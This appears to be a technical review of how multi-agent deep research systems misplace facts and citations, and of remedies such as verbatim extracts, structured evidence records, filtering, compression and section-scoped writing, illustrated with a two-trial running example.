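Unrelated text seems to do less harm to stronger models, at least on simple tasks. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested this with BABILong, which hides short facts about people and objects in filler text from books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length in two ways. One method removed only filler, where there was any, and kept all the facts. The other removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained.

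| Model | Full prompt | Filler removed | Change after removing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | −13.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | −17.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | −43.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | −61.3 points |

Removing filler helped the two weaker models but made no significant difference to Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Arjmandi suggests the stronger models had little room to improve. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so something other than filler probably caused most of its errors. A quarter of the prompts had no filler to remove, so the averages understate the effect on the rest.

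The benefit of removing irrelevant material also depended on the task. In a test where the model had to navigate a network of links, removing irrelevant links had no significant effect on any of the four models. In another, the model had to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation with several identical requests. Removing the other parts of the conversation lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 11.2 points, perhaps because those parts helped it keep track of the order.

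The evidence is less clear for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave models descriptions of scientific papers and asked questions such as whether a chain of citations connected two of them. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions at each length, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested no shorter inputs, so it would not show any harm that occurs before 200,000 tokens.

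Tran and Saparov found no clear difference between filler made of computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages and other citation networks in the same format. GPT-5.6 Luna scored poorly with every kind of filler, which left less room for similar material to lower its scores further, so this result may not contradict the finding that similar material does more harm.

Other recent results suggest that longer inputs still reduce performance on some tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that models' recall of facts stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while their ability to track a series of changes declined. A report writer needs both abilities, for instance to find trial A's results and to recognise which figure is final.

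*You don't need long context* (2026) describes coding agents that worked with a limited context window and condensed older material when the window filled up. On one programming benchmark, the best setting raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, Opus 4.5 gained as much as 5.6 points. These gains come from the best of several settings, so a developer who picked a setting in advance might see less improvement.

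Models without special training can still be easy to distract. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents initially cut the factual-question scores of the 80-billion-parameter model it introduces by 30% to 40%. However, this was a base model, which had not been tuned to follow instructions.

These results show that unrelated text does less harm in the strongest models, but not that those models have stopped confusing similar sources. Most of the tests asked for a single short answer, but a report contains hundreds of claims, so even a small error rate can leave several misplaced facts.

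### Deciding how much to supply

No number of sources or tokens is safe for every model. Leaving material out also has a cost, as the tests that removed the middle of the prompt show. For a claim that depends on one source, a rough estimate is

accuracy = chance that the source is in the window × accuracy when it is there

Suppose a model with 100 sources always has the one it needs and reports it correctly 90% of the time. If cutting the list to 20 sources raises accuracy to 95% when the necessary source is included, but omits that source in 8% of cases, overall accuracy falls to 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%. The shorter list is better only if it omits the necessary source in fewer than about 5% of cases. This estimate counts every missing source as an error, so it overstates the errors of a model that leaves a gap instead of guessing.

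The first candidates for removal are therefore sources that resemble the right one but aren't needed for the passage. For a section on trial A alone, removing trial B's results probably helps more than removing the same amount of unrelated background. A section that compares the trials needs both sets of results.

A developer can find a suitable amount of source material by testing the system on the material it will use. The system writes the same section several times with only the necessary sources, then with similar sources added, and then with the same amount of unrelated text added instead. Misplaced facts and omissions need separate counts because giving the system fewer sources can reduce misplaced facts but increase omissions.

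## Preparing evidence for the writer

A developer can give the writer either extracts, each from one document, or notes in which another model has combined several documents. Notes are shorter and easier to read, but any mistake in a note becomes part of the writer's evidence.

Suppose a research agent reads the sources on both trials and writes this note: "A trial of 400 patients found a 31% fall in relapse (Sources 1 and 2)." The 31% came from the trial of 90 patients, so the note is wrong before drafting begins. Removing trial B from the context window won't fix the error, because the note already combines the two trials, and comparing the draft with the note won't reveal it, because they match. Separate extracts keep the 31% next to the 90 patients, so the writer can use the right pairing and a checker can find it, though the writer could still mix up the trials.

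### Testing each agent against its own inputs

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where such mistakes enter. They tested three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that writes the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it.

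Most citation tests compare a finished report with its sources. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received. An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes this test, and the agent that wrote the note fails it.

For each sampled sentence that needed a citation, GPT-5 mini looked for supporting passages in the agent's input. It then checked whether those passages had citations and whether the sentence carried them over. The first check to fail determined the error type. The examples below apply the four types to the two trials.

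| Error type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input does not fully support the sentence | "In trial A, relapse fell 31%", when the input gives 12% |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that has no citation | Trial B's 31%, taken from a note that names no source |
| Uncited output | The input has a citation but the sentence has none | Trial B's 31% with no citation |
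| Insufficient citations | The sentence leaves out a citation it needs | Trial B's 31%, citing only Source 1 |

Verbatim extracts had a simpler test. The full page had to support the extract, because cutting a passage out of a page can change its meaning.

These categories don't separate context bleeding from other errors. A figure taken from the wrong trial counts as a hallucination, just as an invented figure does. But some published examples look like bleeding. One AI-Q research agent wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited did not contain the percentage, which came from other documents the agent had read.

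### Error rates for one document and for several

Hirsch and colleagues used 20 research questions and sampled up to ten items per agent for each question.

| System | Agent and its output | Model | Items with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher: extracts from single pages | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| | Searcher: summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| | Researcher: notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
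| | Planner: outline | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| | Orchestrator: final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: extracts from single pages | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| | Searcher: summaries of single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| | Researcher: notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| | Reporter: draft chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| | Orchestrator: final report | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher: summaries of single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
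| | Researcher: notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| | Orchestrator: final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Human annotators agreed with the program's labels for 76% of a separate sample of 50 AI-Q sentences, so small differences between agents mean little. The gap between single-page work (0.9% to 14.9%) and AI-Q's summaries of several pages (62.0%) is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

However, the number of pages is only one difference. Extracts are also easier to get right than summaries, because copied text can't contain an invented figure and is cited to the page it came from. Different models wrote the summaries, and AI-Q's came from a commercial search service. MS-Agent leaves pages under 2,000 characters unchanged, so some of its "summaries" may be exact copies.

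TrajectoryKit provides a cleaner comparison because all its agents run on the same small model, so a change of model can't explain why its error rate rose from 14.9% for single-page summaries to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report. But the later agents had harder tasks, and the orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a real source, which is not a merging error. Merging may therefore have contributed to the rise, but these results don't show how much.

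Writing in smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem by itself. MS-Agent's reporter wrote one chapter at a time, yet 61.6% of its sampled sentences had errors, and 78% of those errors were hallucinations. The test excludes mistakes already present in an agent's input, so the reporter introduced these errors itself.

### Tracing errors in the final report

Not everything in a researcher's notes reaches the report, so Hirsch and colleagues traced errors from the final report back to their origin. They started with sentences whose citations did not support them and tested the agent that wrote each one. If that agent passed, they tested the agent that had supplied the passage it used, and continued until an agent failed or they reached a web page.

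| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors traced to other agents | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | Reporter 47.4% | None |
| Hallucinations among all errors | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's researchers made errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences, but only 14.8% of the errors in final reports were attributed to them. One reason is that the search for an error's source stops at the first failing agent it finds. If a researcher writes a false note and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 14.8% figure therefore probably understates the harm from bad notes.

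Most of the errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports involved citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A program could fix this formatting fault by replacing each note's identifier with the web addresses stored in the note.

Other errors had passed through several agents. One AI-Q researcher cited an OECD survey for figures on the share of pension investors' assets in infrastructure, but the figures came from other documents in its input. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation from the researcher's note into the report, and passed its own test because its sentence matched the note.

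In another case, a search summary described a US Space Force commitment to share tracking data, but the commitment appeared in none of the retrieved pages. A researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator included it in the report.

### Replacing notes with extracts

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the notes from AI-Q's researchers with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The researchers still influenced which pages the orchestrator saw, but it no longer saw their wording. The second kept the notes and added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The table gives averages with their standard errors.

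| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gains in recall are uncertain given their standard errors, though the researchers call them substantial. If the results for the first two versions were independent, the standard error of their difference in recall would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, which is more than the 5.2-point gain. The 6.5-point gain in precision is about 1.8 times its standard error. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a more precise result, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

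The instruction to use cited information did about as well on recall, but it probably fixed a different problem, missing citations. After the change, sentences without citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while the share of all errors that began with researchers rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Extracts could prevent the false note about 400 patients, which the instruction can't filter out because the note has two citations. Extracts are therefore the better choice against bleeding, although the experiment didn't measure bleeding separately.

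### What each evidence record should hold

An extract is safest when its record also identifies what the figure describes. A record for trial B might contain these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E7 |
| Subject | Trial B |
| Measure and value | Fall in relapse, 31% |
| Conditions | 90 patients, final results |
| Quotation | The sentence giving the result and the one naming the trial |
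| Source | Source 2, with its title, date, web address and the position of the quotation |
| Question it answers | How far did the drug reduce relapse? |

Existing systems use parts of this design. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research system whose records contain an identifier, a verbatim quotation, a short summary, the requirement the finding meets, the web address and the search task. No model rewrites a record after it enters the store. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that also stores the journal, year and study design with each claim from a medical paper, so a small trial doesn't look like a review of many trials.

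The quotation and the summary need separate fields. In Guan's system, the model copies a quotation but doesn't report its position, because models often miscount. A program then searches the document for the quotation and drops the claim if it finds no close match. It matched 97% of quotations from the main model and about 90% from Llama 3.1 70B. The program checks only the quotation, so the summary needs a separate check.

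A model can also extract the wrong result from a single document. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) asked four models to find the statistics behind a stated finding in social science papers. For one paper, the correct statistics were how often people described others' basic mental states (9.7% for outsiders and 27.6% for members of their own group), but a model returned the figures for complex mental states (0.5% and 3.6%). Recording exactly what each figure measures makes such mistakes easier to spot.

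Several records may report the same fact. Merging them saves space, but they should be merged only if they agree. Guan's system first groups claims with similar wording, then uses a second model to check that each claim implies the other. Without this check, the share of correctly paired claims fell from 90% to 71%. "Relapse fell 12% in trial A" and "relapse fell 31% in trial B" are similar sentences, but neither implies the other, so the check should keep them apart. If the trial names were missing from both records, the two results would look like conflicting findings from one trial.

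Merged records should keep every source and show real disagreements. *DeepEvidence* (2026) instructs a biomedical research agent to keep conflicting results as separate entries, each with its own source, and to give them a shared conflict label. Guan's system also links conflicting claims. Its summaries presented both sides of 61% of known conflicts between news articles, compared with 18% for a model that summarised the articles directly.

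Good records don't guarantee accurate citations. Zhao and colleagues report citation accuracy of 68.5% and 73.3% for two versions of VeriTrace, compared with 78.3% for WebWeaver. The systems ran on different models, so this isn't a fair test of their records, but the results don't suggest that detailed records are enough. Detailed records also cost more to produce. Guan's whole process cost about eight times as much as asking a model for a summary directly, although it cut the time a person needed to check each claim from 31 seconds to 9.

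### Filtering and reranking

A filter removes sources or passages that the writer doesn't need. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) tells a model to keep a document when in doubt, but to remove one about a different person with a similar name, such as a document about Tony Richardson when the subject is Terry Richardson. A filter for the two trials would need a similar rule, because one that checks only the topic would keep trial B in the evidence for trial A.

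Filters vary widely in how much relevant material they discard. *NeocorRAG* (2026) reports that its filter removed an average of 1.48 documents per question, of which 1.44 were irrelevant. The remaining set had a recall of 80.6%, compared with 46.9% for another filter. In *Deep-Reporter* (2026), filtering raised the precision of the evidence for reports with text and images from 33.6% to 47.9%, which left about half of the material unhelpful.

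Reranking uses a second, usually slower, model to reorder the search results so the system can keep only the best few. Koneru and colleagues tested it within single papers. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, which rise when a model finds the right content and fall when it includes extra content.

| Text the model received | Finding the hypothesis | Finding the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
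| Top 5 paragraphs from search | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Top 20 paragraphs from search | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Best 5 of 30 after reranking | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a search model trained for the task | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Only the correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Reranking helped, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found statistics best when given the whole paper. Even with the correct paragraph, the average score for statistics was only 0.52, so better search can't fix every error. The scores may also overstate the models' accuracy. Based on the study's published counts, the extract about the wrong mental states would score about 0.57, even though its percentages were wrong.

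The benefit of reranking also depends on the material. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) kept about a fifth to a quarter of the text after reranking. On general-knowledge questions, citation precision rose from 51% to 69%, but the share of expected answers that appeared in the output fell from 34% to 25%. On questions about research papers, citation precision fell from 48% to 39%.

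### What compression adds and what it leaves out

Compression shortens the remaining evidence by selecting parts of it or rewriting it. Rewriting carries the same risk as merged notes. Mody had a small Qwen model answer questions using summaries from a compressor called RECOMP, and cite those summaries. Citation precision was 86% when an automatic judge compared the answers with the summaries, but only 12% when it traced the summaries back to the original text.

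Mody calls this "attribution laundering". The 12% is uncertain because a summary may combine several source passages, but the program accepted a passage only if it supported the summary by itself. A second judge found a similar gap on 100 of the questions, 78% against 13%. Citations therefore need to point to the original text, even if the writer reads a shorter version.

Selecting text adds fewer unsupported statements than rewriting it. *EffComp* (2026) reports that the original text did not support 25% of the passages shortened by its own selection method, compared with 34% and 53% for two methods that rewrite. The 25% may be partly due to mistakes by the three small models that judged the passages, but deleting words can also change what a sentence means.

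The main weakness of selection is that it can leave out a qualification in another sentence. Suppose Source 2 reports that relapse fell 31%, then adds in the next sentence that this happened only in patients who completed treatment. An extract with only the first sentence would be an exact quotation but misleading. Hirsch and colleagues' test might not catch this, because it checks whether the page supports the extract, not whether the extract omits something important.

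*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses with texts of about 3,000 tokens. Some texts contained a fact that held only under a stated condition. In others, a name could refer to either of two subjects, so the shortened text had to keep the evidence that distinguished them. The table shows how often six of the 17 compressors succeeded.

| Compressor | Method | Kept the condition | Kept both subjects |
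|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, extractive version | Selects text | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| EXIT | Selects text | 25.1% | 41.9% |
| BRIEF-Pro | Rewrites text | 61.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General model | 50.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General model | 85.2% | 71.2% |

BRIEF-Pro usually kept the condition but almost always lost one of the two subjects, which would be a serious fault in a section comparing two trials. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, kept all the necessary evidence in only 66.8% of cases across the benchmark.

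These tests cut the text to between a twelfth and a twenty-seventh of its length, and milder cuts did less harm. When Man and colleagues raised the length limit from half to twice the default, the share of cases in which the three strongest models kept all the evidence rose by an average of 32.8 percentage points, compared with only 3.9 points for the three weakest.

Small changes in wording can also remove qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a change from past to present tense as one way a summary can overgeneralise. "Relapse fell 31%" describes the patients in trial B, while "the drug reduces relapse by 31%" implies that the result applies to patients in general. The extractor can guard against this by keeping the original sentence and its neighbours, and by recording the population and any conditions in separate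 fields.

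## Writing each section from its own evidence

A model can use the wrong record even when every record is accurate. Scoped context makes this less likely by showing the model only the records for the section it is writing. The method depends on an outline that assigns records correctly, and it gives the model less information about the rest of the report.

### WebWeaver's procedure

WebWeaver, the system Li and colleagues described in September 2025, starts drafting with an outline that lists evidence identifiers under each heading. The procedure has six steps:

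1. The writer takes the next section in the outline.
2. It requests the records whose identifiers the outline lists for that section.
3. It reviews those records and the sections already written, chooses the best evidence and plans the section.
4. It writes the section, with citations.
5. The system removes the records from the context window and leaves a placeholder message.
6. The writer returns to step 1, or stops if no sections remain.

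Suppose the outline lists record E3, which contains trial A's 12%, under "Results of trial A" and record E7, which contains trial B's 31%, under "Results of trial B". The writer sees each record only while drafting its section. But the finished text stays in the context window, so the writer can still read the 12% in its own draft when it reaches trial B.

On a set of 100 research tasks, WebWeaver stored an average of about 112 pages per report and extracted about 67,000 tokens of evidence from them. It then wrote an average of about 26,000 tokens of text in 25 steps. If each record belonged to only one section and all sections were the same length, the writer would read about 2,700 tokens of evidence per step instead of all 67,000. The table adds the outline (about 4,900 tokens) and the text written so far to this per-step figure.

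| Point in the report | Tokens in the window with all the evidence | Tokens with the section's evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| First section | 72,000 | 8,000 |
| Halfway | 85,000 | 21,000 |
| Last section | 97,000 | 33,000 |

These are rough estimates, partly because an outline can list a record under several headings. If it listed every record three times, each step would need about 8,100 tokens of evidence, still only an eighth of the total. Most of the growth in the last column comes from the draft. By the last section, the earlier text is about nine times as long as the new evidence.

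### Comparison with a writer given everything

Li and colleagues compared this procedure with a writer that had the whole evidence store in its context window. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4. The scores for insight and readability compare each report with a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

| Measure | All the evidence | Section's evidence only |
|---|---|---|
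| Citation accuracy | 86.73% | 93.37% |
| Support for claims, on a second set of tasks | 90.95 | 98.73 |
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that a judging model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, found to support their claims. The share of unsupported citations halved, from 13.27% to 6.63%. The scoped reports averaged about 201 supported citations each, which implies roughly 14 unsupported ones. With the same total number of citations, the other writer's error rate would give about 29.

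That is a useful improvement, but scoping doesn't account for most of WebWeaver's accuracy. Even with all the evidence in its context window, the writer beat the best commercial system in the comparison, a Gemini research agent, which scored 78.30%. Much of that lead probably comes from Claude Sonnet 4 and the way WebWeaver collects evidence.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The scoped writer had less text to read, and the planner had chosen its evidence for each section, so it had fewer identifiers to confuse. Its reports were also substantially longer, and longer reports may make different kinds of claims. Both writers produced their reports in several steps, so the experiment mainly compares the evidence available at each step. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the result "definitive evidence" that writing section by section is essential.

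The researchers also didn't count context bleeding, but a checker could still do so from their reports. For each unsupported claim, the checker could search the whole evidence store for a record that supports it. If the only such record belonged to another section, bleeding would be a likely explanation. Comparing the number of these cases for the two writers would show how much of the gain came from reducing bleeding.

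### The same procedure with other models

Restricting the evidence doesn't guarantee accurate citations. Li and colleagues ran WebWeaver with four models, and the results varied enormously.

| Model | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 25.00% | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.14% | 65 |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.25% | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.37% | 201 |

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, summarised pages and extracted evidence in every version, so the differences probably arose in planning and writing. Li and colleagues say that models of about 30 billion parameters often struggle to follow instructions through a long series of tool calls. WebWeaver's writer has to request its own evidence, so a model that requests the wrong identifiers, or writes without requesting any, loses the benefit of a well-organised store.

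Qwen3 30B's citation accuracy rose from 25% to 85.90% after further training on about 3,300 examples of planning and 3,100 of writing. The planner and writer both improved, so the result doesn't show which had caused more of the errors. MS-Agent's chapter writer made errors in most of its sampled sentences, which is another reason not to rely on the procedure alone.

A simple safeguard is to have a program read the identifiers from the outline and put the matching records in the prompt, so the model can't skip this step or mistype an identifier. The program can't correct a bad outline.

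### VeriTrace's three stages

VeriTrace, which Zhao and colleagues described in May 2026, uses a program in this way. It also adds a stage between the outline and the prose, in which a model plans each section's claims.

| Stage | What the model reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Outline planner | Findings on every topic and a list of the available records | Sections, each linked to certain topics |
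| Section planner | Findings on the section's topics, a list of the relevant records and the plans for earlier sections | Claims, each linked to two to five records |
| Section writer | The planned claims, the quotations linked to them and the end of the text written so far | Prose with citations |

The section planner receives each record's number, the question that record answers, and findings that another model has already organised, but not the quotations. The writer receives only its own section's quotations, and can use them to check whether each planned claim matches the source's wording.

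VeriTrace also removes citation markers from earlier plans and text before passing them to the model. Otherwise, a model writing about trial A might copy a citation to Source 2 from the section on trial B. After the model writes a section, a program deletes any citation number that isn't in the section's plan and logs the deletion.

In a published example about how the world's wealthiest governments invest, VeriTrace collected 594 records that shared 103 citation numbers. It planned 52 claims across eight sections, an average of 6.5 per section. With at most five citation numbers per claim, an average section would draw on no more than about 33 of the 103.

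Each claim must have two to five records, so if only one source reports trial A's result, the planner might add a record on trial B because it addresses the same question. Allowing a single record would avoid this, but it would also make it easier to base a broad claim on thin evidence.

A more basic limitation is that the final filter checks citation numbers rather than facts. If the section on trial A says that relapse fell 31% and cites Source 1, the filter accepts the citation because Source 1 belongs in that section, even though the claim is false. VeriTrace gives each web page one number, so the number also doesn't show which quotation from the page is supposed to support the claim.

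Zhao and colleagues did not test this writing process separately. They removed other parts of VeriTrace one at a time, then all together, but kept the same three writing stages in every version. Their comparison of VeriTrace with WebWeaver on the same Qwen model measured report quality, not citation accuracy. VeriTrace's citation accuracy is therefore a result for the whole system. The researchers acknowledge that it "cannot fully prevent citations from drifting away from their sources".

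### Choosing evidence by title or by sentence

Earlier systems chose evidence for each section in simpler ways. STORM, a 2024 system that writes Wikipedia-style articles, uses each section's title to search the material it has collected. It needs no list of identifiers and can write several sections at once. Li and colleagues argue that searching by title brings in irrelevant evidence, and that writing sections separately makes their content and style inconsistent.

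A section title may not be specific enough to find the right evidence. In the example of the two trials, a search for "Effect on relapse in trial A" could also return the main passage on trial B, which has much the same wording. Identifiers let the planner choose the evidence earlier, while it has both the findings and the outline. But it can still choose wrongly, and if it reads only short summaries, it could confuse the trials too.

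A model can also choose evidence for each sentence. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues had a model select passages from the sources, group them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then write each sentence from its group. The selected passages also serve as the citations, so there is no need to find a matching source afterwards.

Scoping by sentence can prevent errors that scoping by section allows. A section called "Clinical results" would need the records for both trials, so the writer could swap their figures. With scoping by sentence, the writer would receive only E3 for the sentence on trial A and only E7 for the sentence on trial B. Errors can still arise when the model groups the evidence. If it groups trial A's 400 patients with trial B's 31%, the writer will probably merge them into one claim that cites both passages.

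VeriTrace falls between the two approaches. It links records to individual claims, as a sentence-by-sentence method does, but the writer sees all of a section's claims and quotations together. This makes it easier to write connected paragraphs, although the writer can still attach a figure from one claim to another in the same section.

### Developers' experience with separate writers

*Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a research agent built by LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents. In early versions, several agents wrote sections at the same time. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed because the agents were poorly coordinated. LangChain replaced these agents with a single model call that writes the whole report from the user's request and all the research findings.

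LangChain still uses separate context windows for research. When a single agent compared three AI companies' approaches to safety, its search tool returned material on all three companies in one long block. The agent had to keep all of it in its context from one search to the next, and it researched each company less thoroughly. In the new version, an agent working on one company doesn't see the other agents' search results, and it cleans up its findings before passing them on.

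Anthropic made a similar choice for its Claude Research product. According to LangChain, several agents do the research, but one main agent writes the report in a single call. LangChain argues that conflicts between agents usually do more harm when the agents are writing than when they are reading. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* adds that the product has a separate agent for citations.

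The same argument appears in software development. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) summarises the view of Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. Agents working in parallel can unknowingly make different decisions about style or design, and their work then doesn't fit together. Cognition suggested having agents work one after another, each with full knowledge of what came before.

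By April 2026, Cognition (2026) had softened its position enough to add some multi-agent processes to Devin. However, ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that only one agent at a time makes changes in these processes, while others do work such as reviewing code.

More generally, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work only where each part can have a truly separate context. For instance, research on markets in Asia and Europe can proceed separately, but closely connected tasks should stay with one agent. Separate contexts help most when a task produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job. Anthropic also warns that information gets lost when agents hand work to one another, and that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent.

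These accounts are good evidence that uncoordinated parallel writing produces disjointed reports, since LangChain built such a system and replaced it. They are weaker evidence against scoped context. WebWeaver and VeriTrace write their sections in order, and each writer can read at least some of the earlier text. The developers also focused mainly on whether the parts fitted together, and they don't report how many facts were misplaced.

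Writing the whole report at once is also risky, because the findings on every subject are in the context window together. Zhao and colleagues list a citation accuracy of only 34.74% for LangChain's system running on GPT-5, with about 22 supported citations per report. GPT-5 came out after LangChain switched to writing the report in one call, so they probably tested that version. The low score shows that a coherent writing process can still produce poor citations, but not that writing in one call caused the errors, because the systems in the list use different models and collect evidence differently.

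### Repetition and contradictions

A writer that can't see other sections may repeat the drug's history in each one. WebWeaver's writer can avoid this by reading the finished sections. VeriTrace deals with it earlier by showing each section planner the plans for earlier sections and telling it to skip anything they already cover. Plans are shorter than finished text, and a repeated claim is easier to remove from a plan than from a paragraph.

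Both solutions require the system to work in order, so they lose the speed that first attracted LangChain to parallel writing. A more detailed outline may recover some of it. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose outline gives every section a "throughline", a statement of how the section advances the report's argument and connects to the sections around it. A writer could use it to stay within its part of the argument without reading the evidence for neighbouring sections. However, a throughline doesn't show which facts another section has already used.

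Contradictions are harder to avoid than repetition. Trial A's interim report might show a 15% fall in relapse, and its final report a 12% fall. If the outline assigns the interim report to the introduction and the final report to the results section, the two sections can give different figures even though each matches its own evidence. Checking each section only against its own sources won't reveal the contradiction.

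It is better to settle such conflicts before drafting. In VeriTrace, when a new finding contradicts an old one, a model records both claims, which one it kept, and why. The system could then give the same value to every section that mentions the result. That would make the report consistent, but a wrong choice would also appear in every section. The reason for the choice therefore needs to stay with the record.

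### Evidence that more than one section needs

A source on trial A might be relevant to sections on effectiveness, safety and cost, so the outline can list its identifier under all three headings. WebWeaver removes the source after the first section and retrieves it again for the next. This uses extra tokens, but the writer doesn't have to remember the details.

Giving a writer a record of one result is safer than giving them a whole web page. For example, the writer of the safety section can receive the number of side effects without the relapse figures.

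When a VeriTrace search for one topic produces a finding on another, the system links the whole search to both topics. If a search on trial B turned up one useful fact about trial A, all the records from that search would become available to the planner of trial A's section. The planner then selects records for each claim, which should exclude most of the irrelevant ones, but it starts with more records than it needs.

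Comparisons can disappear when a writer sees only one section's evidence. One section may accurately report that relapse fell 12% among 400 patients, and another that it fell 31% among 90. Unless a writer sees both results, the report may never mention that the larger effect came from the much smaller trial. Reading the earlier draft helps only if it includes both the result and the number of patients.

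The best solution is to plan a section for the comparison and give its writer both records. The writer could still swap the figures, but the risk is much smaller with two labelled records than with 67,000 tokens of evidence. A program could also copy the values into a table, with the trial's name in each row, and leave the model to explain the difference. VeriTrace supports the planning step, since its outline planner receives findings on every topic and its section planner can mark a claim to be presented as a comparison or table.

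An introduction or conclusion summarises the report, so it should be written last, using the finished sections as its evidence. This keeps it consistent with those sections, but it will also repeat any errors in them, so the system needs to correct them first.

### When the outline assigns the wrong record

If the planner lists E7 under trial A and leaves out E3, the writer sees trial B's result but not trial A's. A writer with the whole evidence store could still find E3. Scoping therefore keeps irrelevant records away from the writer when the outline is right, but it also makes the outline's mistakes harder for the writer to correct.

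A clearly labelled record may keep the error out of the draft. If E7 includes trial B's name and the sentence that identifies it, the writer can see that the record doesn't belong. A program could also compare each record's subject field with the section's subject before drafting begins. The program would need an exception for sections that compare subjects, and it wouldn't catch a record whose subject field was wrong.

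The writer also needs to be able to leave out content that the evidence doesn't support. In Jia and colleagues' example, the outline called for a chart, but the system did not produce it because the evidence contained too few explicit values to plot. In VeriTrace, the outline planner can drop a section if there isn't enough evidence for it. An omission is easier to repair than a false claim, especially if the draft identifies what is missing.

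Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested rules of this kind on scientific writing. They gave two commercial models evidence with deliberate gaps and asked them to write with citations. Without the rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. When the rules restricted them to approved evidence, the models invented no citations and marked the gaps with placeholders. The test covered invented citations rather than misplaced facts, but a writer that leaves a placeholder for one trial's missing result has less reason to fill the gap with a result from another trial.

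A placeholder can also trigger a second search. The system can look for records about trial A that are missing from the outline, add them to the section and have the writer try again. Searching the existing evidence store first takes fewer resources than searching the web, and it would find E3 in this example. The system should record the change in the outline so later checks compare the section with the evidence the writer used.

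### Figures that remain in earlier sections

WebWeaver's writer can still read every figure in the finished sections. VeriTrace limits the earlier text its writer sees to 15,000 characters by default. This may not be much of a restriction, because the report in its published example was only about 25,000 characters long, so the writer of the last section could have seen more than half of it.

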